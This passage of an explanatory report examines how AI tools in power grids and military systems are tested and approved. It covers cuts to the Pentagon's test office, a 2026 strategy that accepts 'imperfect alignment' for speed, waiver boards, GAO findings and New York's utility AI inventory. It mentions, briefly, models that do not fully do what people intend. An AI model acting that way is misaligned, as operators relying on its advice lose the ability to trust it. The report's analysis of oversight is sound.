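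| A large power station or data centre connects nearby | Turn off advice for the affected lines | The tool passes tests with the new power flows |
| A crew has gone four months without practising on its own | Turn off the tool during that crew's shifts | The crew passes the exercise |

A single harmful recommendation wouldn't disprove the company's 1% claim. In a year with 75 overloads, a tool that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of making at least one. Three or more in a year would be strong evidence against the claim, since the chance of that is only about 4%. But a company that waited for the third before investigating would expose its customers to two more dangerous errors. It can instead restrict the tool and investigate after the first, without having to prove that the original approval was wrong.

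Withdrawing approval should be easier than granting it. The shift supervisor needs the authority to turn the tool off without calling a manager during a storm. The tool can then stay off until the owner of the relevant risk has read the evidence and signed for it.

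## Who checks the testers, and the dispute over speed

The people who produce test evidence often gain from a good result. A developer gets paid and may win further orders, and a programme manager keeps the schedule and the budget. They can mislead the approving official without falsifying anything. Suppose one version of the recognition drone is below standard but has a 20% chance of passing any test by luck. If the manager can run the test three times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 49% (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). Each discarded failure may have a plausible excuse, such as a tired crew or a dirty lens.

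An independent tester can prevent this by approving the plan in advance and seeing every result. Some testers are more independent than others:

| Who tests the drone | Whom they answer to | What they gain from a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | The company | Payment and further orders |
| The programme's own testers | The programme manager | A programme that stays on schedule |
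| The army's operational test agency | The army's leaders | Nothing directly, but the army may badly want the drone |
| The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The defence secretary and Congress | Very little |

Independent testers have a bias too. They may ask for more testing than the risk justifies, because they lose nothing when a useful system arrives late and are more likely to take the blame for a fault they missed than for a delay they caused.

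### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a 91 to 5 vote in the Senate. In an August letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, trace the decision to scandals over poor testing. Their examples include rifles that malfunctioned in the Vietnam War and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

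On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He said an internal review had found functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and he estimated the order would save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order left 30. It also ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times reports.

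The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, examined the results. By January 2026 the test oversight office was back up to 45 authorised civilian posts. The list of programmes it oversees had shrunk from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list for reasons such as cancellation or the end of their testing, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The staff shrank faster than the list, so on GAO's figures the load rose from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post (265/126) to 3.8 (173/45).

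The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was one of the gaps. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. The reorganisation closed the directorate for emerging technologies, according to Military Times, although the office gained new cyber and space units.

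Programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, the shorter purchasing route, get the least attention. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, but by February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the armed services could choose this route to avoid operational and live fire tests. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

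GAO reported a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a weapon where this had happened. For its warning, GAO relied heavily on the views of the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because an office with fewer people will document fewer shortcomings. A better test would be to have outside experts review the test plans for a sample of the programmes that left the list and count the serious omissions.

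Congress has pushed back. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Another measure gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not submitted the report by May 2026.

### Public test reports

Outsiders could once read about weapons' test results in the office's annual reports. According to Warren and Norcross, all the unclassified reports were gone from its website by July 31, 2026. At the end of August, Terrill (2026) reported the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

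The two lawmakers argue that the removal conflicts with the law. The passage they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or restricted. That passage doesn't mention a website, so their case for public access also relies on what Congress intended and on the department's practice over four decades.

Without the reports, outsiders can't easily check whether a known fault persists from one year to the next. An ally considering the same drone would have to ask the US government or the manufacturer, both of which may want the sale to go ahead.

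### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding point to how long the department takes to deliver weapons. In 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. A recognition model chosen at the start of such a programme would be many generations old by the time soldiers received it.

Hegseth sees this delay as a danger to troops and has said the department should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in using them. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he said in a January speech that the department would now treat barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

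Supporters also argue that developers can learn things from field use that they cannot learn from tests. On a test range, the opposing force has to guess how a real enemy would hide its vehicles. Soldiers who use the drone in combat see what the enemy does, and developers can respond within days. If the enemy changes its camouflage nets every month, a model that spends a year in testing may pass a test based on conditions that no longer exist.

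### The 2026 strategy and its waiver board

The Pentagon turned these arguments into policy in an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, the department tells its Chief Digital and AI Office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying models. The department accepts "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

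It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles in data sharing, security authorisation, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. It can't waive the legal bar on full production of a major weapon before its operational test, but the AI test manual and the two test instructions are the department's own rules, so it could waive anything in them that doesn't restate a law. A published list of its waivers would show how much the board has used this power.

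The arrangement also weakens independence less obviously, because one official is responsible for setting the tests, waiving them and meeting a deadline that the tests might cause them to miss. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing, set up the board, and since August 2025 has also supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office, which has to get models into use quickly. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is outside this chain, but has far fewer staff than before.

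Under the strategy, the department judges AI projects mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions, and it ties future funding to those measures. Usage is easy to count but can mislead, because operators who accept every recommendation without reading it would still produce high usage figures. Vendors will also respond to what the department rewards. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, tells them to expect less time for testing and more emphasis on how often they update their products.

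### The June memorandum

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced a 2024 one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

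The text tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also makes assurance one of its four main policies and calls for rigorous testing. It gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

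One clause should help testers directly by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a vendor updated a model after its test without telling the army, the army would be using a different model from the one it approved.

The memorandum also sets a demanding standard for robustness, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can sample conditions inside an operating envelope, but the conditions outside it are unlimited. Testers would have to choose a few, such as snow for a drone approved only for summer, and state which ones they chose.

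### Critics who accept part of the case

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers needed clearing long ago, but argue that the Pentagon didn't build the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys so quickly. On May 1 it increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without adding test staff or facilities to match. It also relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but several of their points are easy to check. For example, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI, and by August the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

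They wrongly say that the June memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. The 30-day aim comes from the January strategy. Their claim that the memorandum doesn't make any office responsible for testing AI independently is better supported. It assigns the writing of test methods, but someone also has to run the tests.

Kane and Chaudhry's most useful distinction is between security accreditation and capability evaluation. In accreditation, officials check whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it. This often takes 12 to 18 months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model several times. Kane and Chaudhry would speed it up by granting provisional approval and monitoring the software continuously. In capability evaluation, testers find out whether the model does what the vendor claims, and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would keep this as a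 separate check that a model always has to pass.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, argues that it is dangerous to give officials more power to waive rules while the workforce that should use that power wisely is shrinking. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* compares fielding untested decision software to fielding a fighter jet without flight tests. The comparison fits the first version of a system better than later ones because, unlike a jet, the software can change every few months.

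### What does delay cost?

Both sides want useful systems in service and dangerous ones kept out. They disagree about how much harm it does to delay a useful system or to field a dangerous one, and the answer depends on the system.

Suppose the army has an update for the recognition drone that would prevent two deaths a month among its own troops if it works. If the update has a serious flaw, it will cause 40 deaths before anyone finds the flaw in the field. Assume also that a test would certainly catch the flaw:

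| Chance of a serious flaw | Length of the test | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 5.4 (0.9 × 2 × 3) | 4 (0.1 × 40) |
| 30% | 3 months | 4.2 (0.7 × 2 × 3) | 12 (0.3 × 40) |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 0.9 (0.9 × 2 × ½) | 4 (0.1 × 40) |

In the first row, the army should field the update at once. In the second, it should test first, because a flaw is more likely. The third row shows that a shorter test can be worthwhile even when a long one isn't. In peacetime the update would save few lives, so waiting would do much less harm and the case for testing would be stronger.

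Testing often doesn't cause the delay that the calculation attributes to it, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Programmes blame problems found in testing for their late delivery, but many began with unrealistic plans, and the tests only revealed the problems. If a programme skips such a test, troops find the same fault later.

Testing may not be the slowest step either. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, none of the department's decision-makers reported getting a security authorisation in under six months. If a one-month capability test can run during a six-month authorisation, skipping the test saves no time.

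### What do field failures cost?

The January strategy promises rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement". That is sensible when failures do little harm and are easy to see, as when an AI assistant misquotes a travel policy, a clerk notices and the developer corrects it. But if a targeting model misclassifies a school as a barracks, the first failure may kill a hundred people.

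People can learn little from even a deadly failure if nobody records what the system got wrong. In a 2024 evaluation by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those are the latest public figures, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct. The Pentagon may have learned a lot about Maven's speed from thousands of strikes, but very little about its accuracy. To measure accuracy, it would have to take a random sample of past targets and establish what was really there. GAO found a similar weakness in ordinary purchasing, and its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI contracts.

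Kane and Chaudhry's main historical example is the Patriot air defence system. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A later review found that operators had no way to question their sensor data. The case is a good warning about automatic systems, but the Patriot had already been tested for decades, so the case supports testing crews with false or misleading data more than longer testing in general.

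### Can continuous testing replace a gate?

A gate is a test that a system must pass before anyone uses it. If each gate takes six months and vendors release a new model every three, troops will always be at least two versions behind. Continuous testing is meant to avoid this delay by running automatic tests on every version and monitoring how it performs in use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the department build continuous benchmarking into its existing test process, with testers comparing models on shared tasks and measures. That could speed up a test gate without removing it, because an automatic benchmark can reject a poor model overnight and leave test crews more time for the good ones.

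Whether 30 days is enough time for testing depends on the claim. On a rig like the grid company's, where each run takes 15 minutes, the 299 clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take about 75 hours. The 2,995 runs needed for 0.1% would take 31 days with the rig running day and night, or under 11 days with three rigs. For many claims, the choice between speed and evidence is therefore partly a choice about how many rigs and testers to pay for. This makes the cuts to the testing office harder to reconcile with the 30-day aim.

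The case for continuous testing is strongest for small updates to a system that has already passed a full test and still does the same narrow task. It is a poor substitute for a full test when the first failure could be irreversible, because monitoring can only detect a failure after it has begun. If the only person who can withdraw the system is a manager whose funding depends on its use, the system may stay in use despite repeated alarms.

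### Do the test rules follow good practice?

GAO's 2025 report, published that December, compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices that leading companies use to develop products quickly. Applied to weapons, these are:

- involving testers early, including in the plan for buying the system
- testing in repeated short cycles
- giving testers the developer's digital models of the system
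- asking users for feedback throughout.

The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the policies for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO also looked at eight programmes and found the practices missing from key documents, such as test strategies.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross say the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026. In November 2025, Hegseth separately ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, simplify test requirements and reduce oversight of testing. GAO didn't assess that order because it had already finished its main analysis.

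GAO's findings support the complaint that traditional testing comes too late to help, but the remedy is to bring testers in earlier and test more often. Because GAO compared written policies, its findings don't show whether programmes that follow the four practices produce safer weapons. The comparison with companies is also limited because a company can usually recall a flawed product, while an army may discover the flaw in battle.

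### The October report on responsible AI

GAO addressed AI itself in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. In 2022, the department set out 64 lines of work for "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

The office has supported this work since 2022, but GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing, including the vacancies in the oversight office described earlier. GAO recommended that the office define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. Without a set schedule, officials could easily miss a model that goes from public release to military use in 30 days. GAO also told the department to address its shortage of people for this work. GAO's earlier recommendation that someone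 take responsibility for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce remains open.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but that count doesn't show how many have passed an independent test. Officials told GAO that the task of the division that promotes responsible AI was to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also reducing regulatory barriers. Those two jobs can conflict, and when a test threatens a deadline, the same division has to decide which comes first.

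### An invented targeting programme

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took a different approach. They invented a programme and followed it through the planning stage of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The imaginary system combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. At each step they asked whether the official guidance told the team clearly what to do:

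| Concern | Guidance for the targeting system | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that a team may overlook |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record that links each release to its data, model and software |
| Upkeep in service | Partial | When to retrain the model, and how much its performance may drift |
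| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and standard criteria for decisions |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight-planning program, so the gaps come mainly from the learned model. These gaps could also weaken the tests, even though testing got the best rating. If the targeting system picks a wrong target in a trial and the team has no record of which data and model went into that release, it may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software fault, corrupted training data or an attack. The team may then fix the wrong thing, and the system may pass the next test by luck.

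Only one of the two researchers had experience of defence purchasing, so that person made all the ratings. A second, independent rater would show how far the results depend on that person's judgement. Their list of main documents also omits the Pentagon's AI test manual, which covers data records and monitoring in some detail, so a review that included it might find fewer gaps. They propose only to add an AI branch within the existing pathway and to write the missing items into the plans that every team already has to produce.

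### Who tests New York's utilities?

The New York inquiry is the energy sector's closest equivalent to these audits. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls it an audit, but the utilities supply the information themselves. The News International reports that they must say what each use of AI does and whether the model is generative or more traditional machine learning. The first filings were due in mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies.

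Utilities use AI for inspections, customer service and modelling outages, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). Rory Christian, chair of the Public Service Commission, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Officials' concerns include privacy and models that invent information.

None of these accounts mentions an independent test. An inventory can show the commission where to look, for instance if several utilities depend on the same vendor's outage model. But unless the commission orders tests, the evidence of how well that model works will come from the utilities and their vendors, both of whom gain from a good result.

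Nuclear power has the strongest outside check, because the NRC can refuse a licence. No comparable body tests a switching tool before a grid company lets it advise an operator, and neither NERC's standards nor the Plum Island exercises fill that gap.

The commission could learn much more from the same filings if it also asked, for any AI that can affect supply, which version the utility tested, under what conditions, and whether the testers report to the manager who bought the tool. It could require an outside test for the riskiest uses.

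Cost is the obvious objection, but utilities can share some of it. Ten companies that use the same tool could split the $2 million trial from the earlier example, each paying $200,000 plus the cost of its own local tests. The vendor shouldn't choose the laboratory.
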